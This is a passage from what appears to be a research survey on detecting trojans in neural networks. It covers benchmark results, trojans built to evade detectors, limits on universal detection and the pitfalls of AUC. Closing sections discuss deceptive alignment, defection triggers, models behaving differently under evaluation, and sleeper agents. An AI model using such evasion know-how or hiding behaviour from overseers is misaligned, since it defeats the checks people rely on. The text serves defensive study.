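| Round | Trojans that were hard to find | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, finding names in text | One type of word trigger | 47% | 90% |
| January 2022, several text tasks | One type of phrase trigger | 32% | 86% |
| August 2022, object detection | Triggers that change an object's label | 67% | 89% |

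The other models in each row include clean ones, so the gaps do not directly compare one kind of trojan with another. But a detector can score well overall and still miss most of one family. In the January 2022 round, detectors with an average AUC of 0.88 classified about two-thirds of the trojaned models in one group as clean. In September 2022, detectors did better on colour filters that changed a whole image than on small polygons, and their accuracy on trojaned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter.

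Some findings reversed between rounds. Detectors had more trouble with less accurate networks in February 2021, but with accurate ones in September 2022. In their account of the February round, the evaluators contradict themselves on whether trojans are harder to find when more of the training data carries the trigger. They suggest that changes in the detectors, the datasets and the balance of settings could explain the differences between rounds.

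The analysis also covered only about 300 models. The evaluators estimated that the settings of the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million, so this was 0.00003% of them. The builders had recorded but not controlled many of the settings that seemed to matter, such as the number of passes through the data. A model may train for longer because its trojan is harder to learn, and then the trojan, rather than the training time, might cause the detector's errors.

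Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with TrojAI's collection by removing every model with one kind of trigger from a training set, rebuilding the detectors, and scoring them only on the missing kind. Repeating this for each kind would show how much of a detector's success depends on training on the same kind of trigger. The training and held-out models would have been built with the same settings, so a drop in score would be much easier to interpret than a drop between rounds.

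### Secret triggers of an announced kind

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, came closer to testing discovery. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and contains 16 trojans. The organisers disclosed 12 of them and kept the triggers of the other four secret.

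The disclosed trojans came from a benchmark introduced in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), and were of three types:

- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiley face or a strawberry.
- Style trojans respond when software redraws the whole image in a texture such as wood grain or jellybeans.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to a real object in the scene, such as a fork or a doughnut.

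For the disclosed trojans, contestants had to produce pictures or captions that help people with no inside knowledge recognise the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 people per question, who chose from eight possible triggers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method in the earlier benchmark, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time. An entry by Yun and colleagues beat that record with an image generator trained to produce patches that fool the network.

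For the secret trojans, contestants could use any means to name the trigger:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Moore and colleagues | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Nicolson | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Yun and colleagues | Found | Found | Found | Found |

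Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is impressive because the triggers could have been almost any object. Three of the secret trojans worked on less than a third of images containing the trigger, and the chair trojan on 17.6%, so the entries did not depend on strong trojans.

The contestants knew much more than a buyer would. They knew that the network contained trojans, so they did not have to decide whether it had any. They also knew that all four secret triggers were natural objects, and they had seen disclosed examples of that type of trojan. Nicolson's method also compared the network with a clean ImageNet network to look for concepts that affected a class only in the trojaned one. The contest is therefore evidence about finding new triggers within a familiar family.

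Results for the disclosed trojans suggest that how easily people can identify a trojan depends heavily on its family. Across the earlier benchmark and the contest, several methods helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, while style trojans stayed hard to identify. The style trojans were strong, with success rates of 82% to 100%, compared with 31% to 43% for the disclosed natural-feature trojans. Casper and colleagues suggest that existing methods may be bad at showing what a style trigger is, or that the people answering the questions may be unable to recognise a style from the pictures. If the second explanation is right, a software detector might do better than the contest scores imply.

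*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a more recent contest, run by the European Space Agency, in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in a new type of model, networks that forecast several related measurements over time. The organisers' description of the task included a diagram of the poisoning process, so entrants could see how the triggers were planted, as at SaTML, but not what they were.

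### Trojans built to evade a detector

An attacker who knows the detectors can do much more damage to their scores than a change of trigger does. In the evasion track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers scored each entry by the highest AUC that any of three standard detectors reached against it. On a scale where 50 is chance, that figure was:

- 94.1 for ordinary trojans;
- 73.9 for the organisers' own evasive trojans;
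- 49.3 for the best entry.

One of the three detectors, MNTD, is a network trained on labelled examples to recognise trojaned networks. The organisers trained it on some of each team's trojans and tested it on the rest, so the test trojans came from an attack family already in its training data. It still did no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time trojans had completely evaded MNTD under such conditions.

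The contest's scoring made the other evasions look more successful than they were. The remaining two detectors used fixed rules, and contestants scored better by pushing the detectors' AUC below 50. But a detector with an AUC of 10 is very good once its verdicts are reversed. Mazeika and colleagues had not foreseen this flaw, but they report that every winning entry still beat their own evasive trojans after accounting for it.

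The new detectors that scored 100 in the final round were tested on trojans planted with the second-place team's method. That round left out the entry rated most evasive, but the measure used to rate it was flawed, so it is doubtful that this entry was harder to catch than the second-place team's.

The defenders finished ahead partly because they had the last move. They knew the trojans would come from the evasion track, and one of the two perfect scores came from a classifier that was trained directly on the networks' parameters and so needed labelled examples. In another round, attackers could have trained their trojans against the new detectors. The final scores show that these trojans left a detectable trace, but not that defenders would win a longer contest.

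Outside a contest, the attacker usually moves last, because a defender has to choose a detector before the model arrives. If that detector is published, the attacker can run it on a trojaned model, alter the training and try again, and needs to succeed only once. Attackers in TrojAI could not do this within a round, because NIST finished the trojaned models before the teams submitted their detectors. The evaluators did respond between rounds, for example by replacing fixed responses in language models when these proved too easy to detect, but they were trying to build a useful contest rather than to defeat a particular detector.

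### Detection with no knowledge of the attack

Pichler and colleagues argue that universal detection, which would need no knowledge of the attack, is impossible. Such detection would be an obvious goal if detectors do badly on families they were not built for. Their argument is statistical rather than cryptographic, so it applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power.

The argument has five premises:

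1. The attacker poisons data. Each of the N training examples comes from a clean distribution P₀, except that the attacker replaces it with probability γ by an example from another distribution, P_b. Training then proceeds as usual.
2. The poisoned examples differ greatly from the clean ones, with TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β for some small β above zero. This helps the defender. Without it the attacker could choose a P_b almost identical to P₀, and detection would be impossible for a trivial reason.
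3. The detector doesn't know P_b. It may, however, have the whole training set and complete knowledge of P₀. A real buyer has only the finished model and some clean samples, so if detection is impossible here it is impossible for the buyer too.
4. The detector must have an error rate of at most α for every pair of distributions that the second premise allows, when clean and poisoned cases are equally likely. Random guessing gives α = 1/2.
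5. The number of possible examples, written |X|, is infinite or very large. An example consists of an input and its label.

If |X| is infinite, the lowest α that any detector can guarantee is 1/2. If it is finite, a detector can guarantee α only when

N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α))].

For large |X|, the right-hand side grows roughly as the square root of β|X|.

The proof works like the birthday problem, in which people in a room are unlikely to share a birthday if the year has enough days. Let clean examples be equally likely to be any of the |X| possibilities. The attacker secretly draws a list of M of them at random, where M is at most β|X|, and takes every poisoned example from the list. The list covers only a tiny part of all the possible examples, so P_b is very different from P₀, as the second premise requires. But a defender who doesn't have the list sees only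 examples that look like random clean ones. The poisoning shows up only if the attacker draws the same entry from the list more than once. When M is much larger than N², that is unlikely, and the detector's error rate is at least

½ · exp(−N²/(M − N)).

With a list of a billion examples and a training set of 10,000, this is about 0.45, barely better than chance. A defender who had the list could check whether suspiciously many training examples were on it.

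Pichler and colleagues calculate how much training data a universal detector would need for an error rate of 10%, with β = 0.001. It would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs, and at least 10¹¹⁶ for MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white. The bound is much lower for small tables of data, such as a well-known table of iris measurements, where it is only in the tens. They also prove that detection becomes possible when |X| is small enough. If only ten different examples exist and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, 50,000 training examples are enough for an error rate below 0.1%, because the defender can count how often each example occurs and compare the counts with P₀.

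The theorem is weak as an account of trojans because its definition of an attack includes no trigger and no target behaviour. In the proof, the poisoned examples are clean examples drawn from a secret list, with their usual labels, so a model trained on them would most likely behave like any other. The proof therefore shows that a defender cannot always detect tampering with the training data, but not that a defender would miss a working trojan. An attack that makes a model misbehave has to teach it something that clean data would not, which may leave more evidence than the attack in the proof.

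Pichler and colleagues partly answer this with a small example in which the attack does have an effect. A classifier has to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The detector projects every training example onto one fixed line and tests whether the projections are distributed as they would be for clean data. An attacker who knows the line moves each poisoned point so that its projection keeps the right distribution, and flips its label. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, which would not raise suspicion, although the poisoning had changed the classifier's decision boundary. A similar attack exists for every choice of line. But a detector that uses only one line is very weak, and one that used the whole plane would probably detect that half the points had moved.

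The result also applies to a defender who has to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. It is consistent with the game of Christiano and colleagues, in which a defender with unlimited computing time often wins, because that defender relies on two restrictions that Pichler and colleagues do not impose. The attacker in the game has to accept a trigger drawn at random and is limited to a fixed class of functions.

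They conclude that designing a universal detector is "an exercise in futility" and that any detector must depend on some assumption, stated or not, about the attacker or the data. They add that detection can still work in specific situations. Trigger inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger, BAIT assumes a fixed sentence as the response, and a classifier trained on TrojAI's models assumes that an attacker trains roughly as NIST does. The theorem doesn't establish how broad such an assumption can be before detection fails. "The trigger is a polygon" is certainly narrow enough to allow detection, and "the attacker changed some of the data" is too broad. Most attacks a buyer might worry about lie between the two.

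## AUC as the measure of success

Most of the benchmark scores quoted so far are AUCs. An AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, which suits a contest between detectors. But a buyer has to accept or reject a single model, and a detector with a high AUC can still miss most trojans or raise mostly false alarms when used for that decision.

### From a threshold to a ranking

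To turn a detector's scores into verdicts, somebody has to choose a threshold t and flag every model that scores above it. Let S₁ be the score of a random trojaned model and S₀ the score of a random clean one. Each threshold then has two rates:

- the detection rate, T(t) = Pr[S₁ > t];
- the false-alarm rate, F(t) = Pr[S₀ > t].

Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots T against F for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. When the threshold falls by a small amount dt, F grows by f₀(t)dt, where f₀ is the density of the clean models' scores. This adds a thin strip of height T(t) to the area. Adding up the strips gives

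AUC = ∫ Pr[S₁ > t] f₀(t) dt = Pr[S₁ > S₀].

The last step holds because the integral is the probability that a trojaned model scores higher than a given clean model, averaged over the scores a clean model might have. Each tie counts as one half.

With a finite test set, AUC is the share of pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the detector gives the trojaned model the higher score. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Changing the 0.9 to 0.61 would leave the AUC the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

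### Why TrojAI changed its measure

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the loss described earlier for its image-classification rounds. Reese and colleagues explain that the early detectors were poorly calibrated, so their losses were high even though their verdicts were often right with a cutoff at 0.5. Cross-entropy also penalises equally wrong verdicts very differently. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trojan incurs a loss of 2.3, one that gives it 0.999 incurs 6.9, and one that gives it exactly 1 incurs an infinite loss. Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities. If a detector keeps them between 0.05 and 0.95, its loss on any model is at most 3.0, and a confident correct answer incurs only 0.05. Because teams were spending so much time on calibration, the programme promoted AUC from a secondary measure on the leaderboard to the main one.

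The change let teams work on telling trojaned models from clean ones, which can take much less data than calibration. *TOP* (2021) presents a detector for TrojAI's early rounds. Given one clean and one trojaned model, it had an AUC above 0.8 in all three rounds the paper covers. It needed between 4 and 32 models, depending on the round, to get its cross-entropy down to 0.5.

AUC does not solve the exact problem that Reese and colleagues describe. If the complaint was that correct verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5 earned poor scores, the programme could have counted correct verdicts at that cutoff instead. AUC uses no cutoff, so a team can top the leaderboard without knowing which scores should count as a detection. Huster and colleagues, who report both measures, call cross-entropy strictly more difficult because it measures calibration as well as accuracy.

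A calibrated probability would also have been useful to buyers whose models are trojaned much less often than the benchmark's. If a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half trojaned, a reported probability s corresponds to evidence of strength s/(1 − s), and a buyer can multiply this by the odds they started with:

new odds = s/(1 − s) × prior odds.

For a buyer who thinks one model in 1,000 is trojaned, a report of 0.999 raises the probability to one half, while a report of 0.95 raises it only to about 2%. A team that clipped its probabilities at 0.95 improved its expected score by discarding the strong evidence this buyer would need. Cross-entropy rewarded calibration in principle, but small test sets and severe penalties for confident errors encouraged teams to avoid extreme probabilities.

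### Averaging over attack families

If a benchmark contains several attack families, its AUC is a weighted average. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each family's share of the trojaned models, and let AUC₁, AUC₂ and so on be the detector's scores when it has to separate each family from the same clean models. Then

AUC = w₁AUC₁ + w₂AUC₂ + …

Suppose a detector always ranks 90% of the trojans above every clean model, but scores the other 10% no differently from clean models. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If an attacker knows about the harder trojans and uses one, the detector does no better than chance. The benchmark's builders could also raise the AUC to 0.974 without any change to the detector, by doubling the number of easy trojans.

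TrojAI's round on Android malware, described earlier, shows the same effect in real data. One detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on trojans made with the Combined Greedy method. If both figures used the same clean models, the formula implies that these trojans made up at most 34% of the trojaned models, since with any larger share the AUC on the rest would have to exceed 1. At a share of 25%, the detector's AUC on the other families would have been 0.95. An attacker choosing between the methods would have had good reason to choose Combined Greedy, which can't be seen from the overall AUC.

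Averaging can also make a useful detector look poor. A detector that identifies 10% of trojans with no false alarms, and does no better than chance on the rest, has an AUC of 0.55. That would put it near the bottom of most leaderboards, even though a buyer could safely reject every model it flagged.

### The same AUC at different thresholds

Even with a single attack family, AUC does not determine how many trojans a detector catches at a threshold somebody would use. A common textbook model assumes that clean and trojaned scores each follow a normal curve with the same spread, and that the trojaned curve sits μ standard deviations higher. The difference between a trojaned and a clean score is then also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation √2, so

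AUC = Φ(μ/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An AUC of 0.95 requires μ ≈ 2.33. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold must also sit 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average. That is the middle of the trojaned curve, so the detector catches only half the trojans. The table gives the detection rates for other cases.

| AUC | At 10% false alarms | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
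|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores need not follow normal curves. The detector that was blind to a tenth of trojans also had an AUC of 0.95, but it catches 90% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose instead that 5% of clean models outscore every trojaned model and the rest score below all of them. The AUC is again 0.95, but the detector catches no trojans at a 1% false-alarm rate. Clean models could score very high in practice, since *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) attributes some of its false alarms to "natural" trojans acquired in ordinary training. Depending on how the scores are distributed, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can catch anywhere from 0% to about 96% of trojans at a 1% false-alarm rate.

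The same problem arises with privacy attacks that guess whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object that AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use. For the attacks they discuss, more than half of the score comes from the half of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate exceeds 50%. That half still contributes almost 0.50 of the 0.95 in the normal example. One simple attack they tested was right 60% of the time on balanced data but did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%.

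The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without written reasoning before each verdict. Reasoning improved accuracy. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe text on average, with false alarms on 15.3% of safe text. With the threshold tightened to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8%, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed the model's confidence towards the extremes, so many of its errors scored as high as its correct detections. The study tested text classifiers rather than trojan detectors and used accuracy instead of AUC, but a trojan leaderboard could rank methods wrongly for the same reason.

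### When few models are trojaned

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many models contain a trojan. If that share of models is π, then

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Take the normal-curve detector with an AUC of 0.95, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, and run it on 100,000 models of which one in 1,000 is trojaned:

| | Trojaned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
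| Flagged | 50 | 999 |
| Passed | 50 | 98,901 |

Only 50 of the 1,049 alarms, about 5%, are real. If half the models were trojaned, roughly as in TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

A stricter threshold raises the share of alarms that are real but misses more trojans. For half the alarms to be real, this detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.007%, and it would then catch only about 7% of trojans.

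Nobody knows how common trojans are, so one in 1,000 is only an illustration. A buyer with a determined enemy might reasonably start from a much higher figure. A 5% chance of a trojan can still be useful, because it is nearly 50 times the starting probability. If the buyer follows each alarm with a slower, more careful scan, the first detector has cut the number of models needing that scan from 100,000 to about 1,000 and kept half the trojans. The same result is bad for a buyer who rejects every flagged model or accuses its supplier.

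Researchers give apparently conflicting advice about AUC and rare events. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) recommends AUC for highly unbalanced test data, while Chegini and colleagues cite work warning that ROC curves can look deceptively good when negatives dominate. Both points follow from the formulas for T and F, which are each computed within one class, so changing the mix of classes does not change the expected AUC. AUC is therefore convenient for comparing detectors across test sets with different mixes, but it does not show how many alarms would be false in a population with few trojans.

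### Six trojans out of six

Several detectors had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round. The test set had 12 models, half of them trojaned according to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on the same round and report the same split in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*.

Suppose a detector with a threshold fixed in advance catches all six trojans. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this is p⁶. Any p for which that chance is at least 5% remains plausible at 95% confidence, so the lower limit is

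0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

The test therefore supports only the claim that the detection rate is above about 61%. By the same calculation, a detector that raised no false alarms on the six clean models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

A perfect AUC is even weaker evidence about verdicts, because it requires only that some threshold separates the two groups, and nobody has to choose that threshold beforehand. It does rule out pure guessing fairly well. There are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12, so a detector that guessed would rank all six trojaned models on top once in 924 attempts, on average. But a decent detector can easily get a perfect score by luck. Under the normal-curve model, a detector with a true AUC of 0.90 would do so on such a test about 22% of the time, and one with a true AUC of 0.95 about 42% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a leaderboard table that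 shows each team's best result, which makes a lucky perfect score more likely, although a team's submissions all faced the same 12 models.

More trojaned models would narrow the range. Catching 29 out of 29 supports a detection rate above 90%, and catching 59 out of 59 supports a rate above 95%. Perfect results are not necessary if the sample is large enough. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which studies software that looks for faults in tests of AI agents, calculates that with 100 known positives, a scanner with a true detection rate of 85% would have a lower limit of about 78%. The main difficulty it describes is finding enough positives when faults are rare. Trojan researchers can make their own positives, but each one requires a training run, which is expensive for language models.

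These limits account only for random variation among models made with the same recipe. They do not cover a change of recipe, such as a switch to weaker trojans, on which one of the detectors with a perfect score did about as well as random guessing.

### What undetectability does to AUC

The theorems from cryptography put a ceiling on AUC. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and trojaned scores. The detection and false-alarm rates at any threshold can differ by at most d, so T ≤ F + d, and T cannot exceed 1. The area under the ROC curve is therefore at most

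∫₀¹ min(x + d, 1) dx = (1 − d)²/2 + d(1 − d) + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2,

where x is the false-alarm rate. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) works through this integral, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) states the result as a theorem about text detectors but notes that it holds for any two distributions. The ceiling is easier to read in the equivalent form 1 − (1 − d)²/2.

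The proof uses d only to limit the gap between T and F, so it still works if d is redefined as the largest such gap at any threshold. Linking the result to undetectability requires this change, because a detector could in principle write a model's entire list of weights into the digits of its score. The original d would then be as large as the distance between the models themselves, even if no efficient procedure could use the difference. A detector combined with a threshold is a procedure that outputs 0 or 1, and the definition of undetectability from Goldwasser and colleagues bounds the gap for every efficient procedure of that kind. As the security parameter grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, so every efficient detector's AUC moves towards 1/2. The AUC cannot settle far below 1/2 either, because reversing the scores would then give a good detector.

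In the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, clean and trojaned models are hard to distinguish even with unlimited computing power. If the statistical distance between them were 0.03, no detector could achieve an AUC above about 0.53.

The inequality also shows how different a benchmark's clean and trojaned models must be for a detector to reach a given AUC. Apart from sampling error, an AUC of 0.95 requires a distance d of at least 0.68. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* points out that low false-alarm rates are more demanding. To catch 90% of positives with 1% false alarms, a detector needs d to be at least 0.89.

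Even when the distance is large, the best detector may not reach the ceiling. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the formula as the best detector's AUC, which is correct only for some pairs of distributions. In the normal-curve example, d is about 0.755 and the ceiling is 0.97, but no detector using those scores can have an AUC above 0.95.

The averaging formula also gives an upper limit on the share of undetectable trojans in a benchmark. If that share is w, an efficient detector scores about 0.5 on them and at most 1 on the rest, so its AUC is at most about 1 − w/2. With a true AUC of 0.95, at most about 10% of the trojans can be undetectable, and with 0.99, at most about 2%. A high score therefore shows that few of a benchmark's trojans are of the hardest kind. But replacing a tenth of the trojans in a perfectly solved benchmark with cryptographic ones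 would lower the best score only from 1 to 0.95.

### Alternatives to a single AUC

There are strong practical reasons to use AUC when test sets are small. It compares every clean model with every trojaned one, so six of each provide 36 comparisons, although these are not independent. The organisers don't have to agree on how serious a false alarm is, and a detector isn't penalised if its scores run from 3 to 7 instead of from 0 to 1. AUC is a sensible first measure for deciding which of two research methods provides more information about trojans.

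A benchmark can deal with the averaging problem by reporting AUC for each attack family and ranking detectors by their lowest score. The detector that was blind to a tenth of trojans would then score 0.5 instead of 0.95, and the one in the Android round would score at most 0.62 instead of 0.87. The lowest score better reflects how a detector would perform against an attacker who can choose the family. However, small families make it unreliable. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching any given trojan, and the test set has ten trojans from each of ten families. There is about an even chance that it will catch seven or fewer in at least one family. The lowest score also covers only the families that the benchmark's builders included.

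To address the threshold problem, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, together with the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes the low rates visible. They prefer this to measures based on the share of alarms that are real, because that share depends on how common positives are (π), which is often unknown. A reader who has the detection and false-alarm rates can calculate the share for any value of π.

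The number of clean models limits how low a false-alarm rate a trojan benchmark can report. Face-recognition researchers use rules of thumb that a test should be large enough to produce at least 10 errors, or more cautiously 30, at the rate it reports. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) turns these rules into a minimum rate of 10/N or 30/N for N comparisons. A trojan benchmark would therefore need 1,000 to 3,000 clean models to report results at a 1% false-alarm rate, and ten times as many for 0.1%. With six clean models, the lowest nonzero false-alarm rate a test can measure is 17%.

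Clean models are easier to find than trojaned ones. NIST referred entrants to the Hugging Face repository for examples of clean language models. But using them for scoring would be a problem, because nobody can certify that they are clean, and a detector might distinguish them from NIST's trojaned models by some difference in how the two groups were made.

Researchers can also fix the threshold before the test and publish the raw counts. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses AUC to measure how well its scores separate trojaned models from clean ones, then evaluates the finished detector, MIST, at a single threshold. That threshold is the 99.9th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, so about one clean model in 1,000 should exceed it if clean scores follow that distribution. The paper reports how many trojaned and clean models MIST classified correctly and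 incorrectly. A buyer can use those counts to calculate both error rates and the uncertainty in each, and could apply the same threshold to a single model.

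## Hidden mechanisms that nobody planted

Someone deliberately planted every trojan described so far, and benchmark builders can score a detector because they know which models they trojaned. Ordinary training can also leave hidden mechanisms in a model. AI safety researchers worry, for example, that a model could learn to behave well in training in order to act differently later. They have no labelled collection of such models, so they study planted versions, which may be easier or harder to detect than versions that arise from ordinary training.

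### Deceptive alignment as a kind of trojan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had this worry partly in mind when it designed its game about recognising triggers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes an AI system that reasons about the objective its developers are training it on, and performs well unless it sees clues that it has left training. An input with such clues is a "defection trigger". The analogy works as follows:

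| Planted trojan | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Clean model | Robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training |
| Trojaned model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger |
| Attacker | Ordinary training |

In both cases, the good and bad models behave alike on typical inputs and differently on rare ones, so ordinary testing doesn't separate them. The cryptographic theorems also imply that in the worst case, where training could produce any model at all, no efficient detector could reliably tell from the weights whether a model was deceptive.

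Training would remove frequent misbehaviour, so a deception that survives must be rare. ARC assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters might then see about a billion examples, so a deception that appeared on one input in a million would appear about 1,000 times. In ARC's game, a defender with unlimited computing time can usually recognise a trigger rare enough to survive training.

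### Where the analogy fails

That defender relies on fresh models trained on samples that probably don't include the randomly chosen trigger. But a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and a fresh model may become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC concludes that this defence seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy. Other methods that push a model towards simpler or more typical behaviour might favour deception, if reasoning about consequences is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

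The attacker who plants a trojan can also produce its trigger at will, which lets benchmark builders measure the attack success rate (ASR). Nobody has the trigger for a deceptive model. It might be a recent date, a tool that really works or the absence of anything resembling a test, and it could vary between occasions. Trigger inversion searches for one small pattern that works on many inputs, and a deceptive model might have no such pattern.

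The model may also detect that it is being tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can behave differently during evaluations. This could mislead any detector that runs the model. Weight analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't run the model, but it usually learns from labelled examples, and there are none for deceptive models.

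ARC suggests some changes to its game that would narrow these gaps. The attacker could choose the trigger, provided it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The defender could also see a record of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can watch a model being trained.

### A treacherous turn that did not appear

TrojAI's evaluators tried to make a deceptive mechanism arise without planting it. They looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an agent hides a behaviour from its human observers until they can no longer stop it. They used reinforcement learning in simple simulated environments, where a signal or another agent stood in for the observer and the rewards favoured such a turn. No treacherous turn arose in any environment they explored, but they could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data or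 by training agents to imitate it.

This experiment is weak evidence about large language models. A real treacherous turn requires an agent to understand that someone is observing it and to plan around that, which may be beyond a small agent in a simple world. The experiment shows that rewarding a turn is not always enough to produce one. It also shows why successful planting is a poor guide to how often a behaviour arises naturally, since the evaluators planted the behaviour easily but never saw it arise on its own.

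### Clean models that detectors get wrong

A more ordinary kind of unplanted mechanism is the natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that a clean model picks up in normal training. TrojAI's evaluators came to prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent. They mainly worried that detectors would flag these weaknesses as planted trojans.

They started by taking each team's best submission in each of the first 12 rounds and picking out the clean test models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. Across these rounds, this gave 126 of 1,730 clean models, about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% by round.

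The evaluators then looked for what these models had in common by comparing their training settings with those of thousands of randomly chosen groups of clean models. In round 4, the only setting that stood out was strong adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs optimised to fool it. In round 5, half of the misclassified models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in that round. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings were classified correctly. The misclassified models may have contained trigger-like weaknesses, or the detectors may have performed poorly on an unfamiliar dataset.

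For a more direct test, the evaluators attacked models from the last image-classification round. They optimised patches to make each model misread traffic signs in a consistent way. They tried three sizes of patch, both on the sign and in the background, and repeated each attack from five random starting points. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, like the polygons that TrojAI planted as triggers.

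Most patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. But some small patches on the sign worked unusually well on trojaned models, and many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the attacks produced the same wrong answer as that trigger. Once the evaluators set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and trojaned models largely disappeared. They report that no remaining patch of this kind succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked.

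The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities were less severe than planted trojans and did not appear to distort the benchmark's scores. That conclusion is reasonable for weaknesses that look like polygons, the only kind they searched for. But this round was poorly suited to studying false alarms, because only one of its 108 clean test models had been misclassified by half of the teams.

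A natural vulnerability need not be a patch. If a classifier of satellite images has learned that soccer fields go with schools, it may mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school. An enemy who noticed this could build a soccer field on a base to disguise it. To look for such weaknesses, the evaluators compared the model's error rates on images of the same class with and without some attribute. Their score was

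S = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)],

where p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. A score far from zero means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

They tested this on a network trained to recognise about 60 kinds of place, using more than a million satellite images. For military facilities, the network's error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 was very different from its error rate on the rest, with a score of −14.3. The evaluators tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, but chance could not produce such a large score even in a search of that size. Confounding might explain it, because the method assumes that time of day is independent of the image's other attributes, and images from that hour could show different regions or kinds of base.

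The network was right only 67% of the time overall, so this may be ordinary unreliability that an attacker could exploit, rather than anything like a planted trojan. The evaluators did not test whether detectors flag high-scoring models more often, leaving that for later work.

TrojAI's work on natural trojans in language models studied only planted trojans. It examined attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. One 9-billion-parameter model gave condescending answers when a prompt contained the word "thick". Over five prompts, the word received more attention in this model than in a clean model or one with a different trigger. The evaluators believe that natural trojans are harder to detect than planted ones, but this experiment could not test that, and it required knowing the trigger.

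### Sleeper agents and hidden objectives

Other researchers plant more complex behaviours in language models and ask auditors to find them. These models are called "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models whose planted trojans survived safety training. That year, researchers at Anthropic used probes of the model's activations to detect when a sleeper agent was defecting, which was early evidence that activations can reveal a hidden behaviour. But the sleeper agents had been trained to switch between two behaviours, and a planted switch may leave a clearer signal than one that arises on its own.

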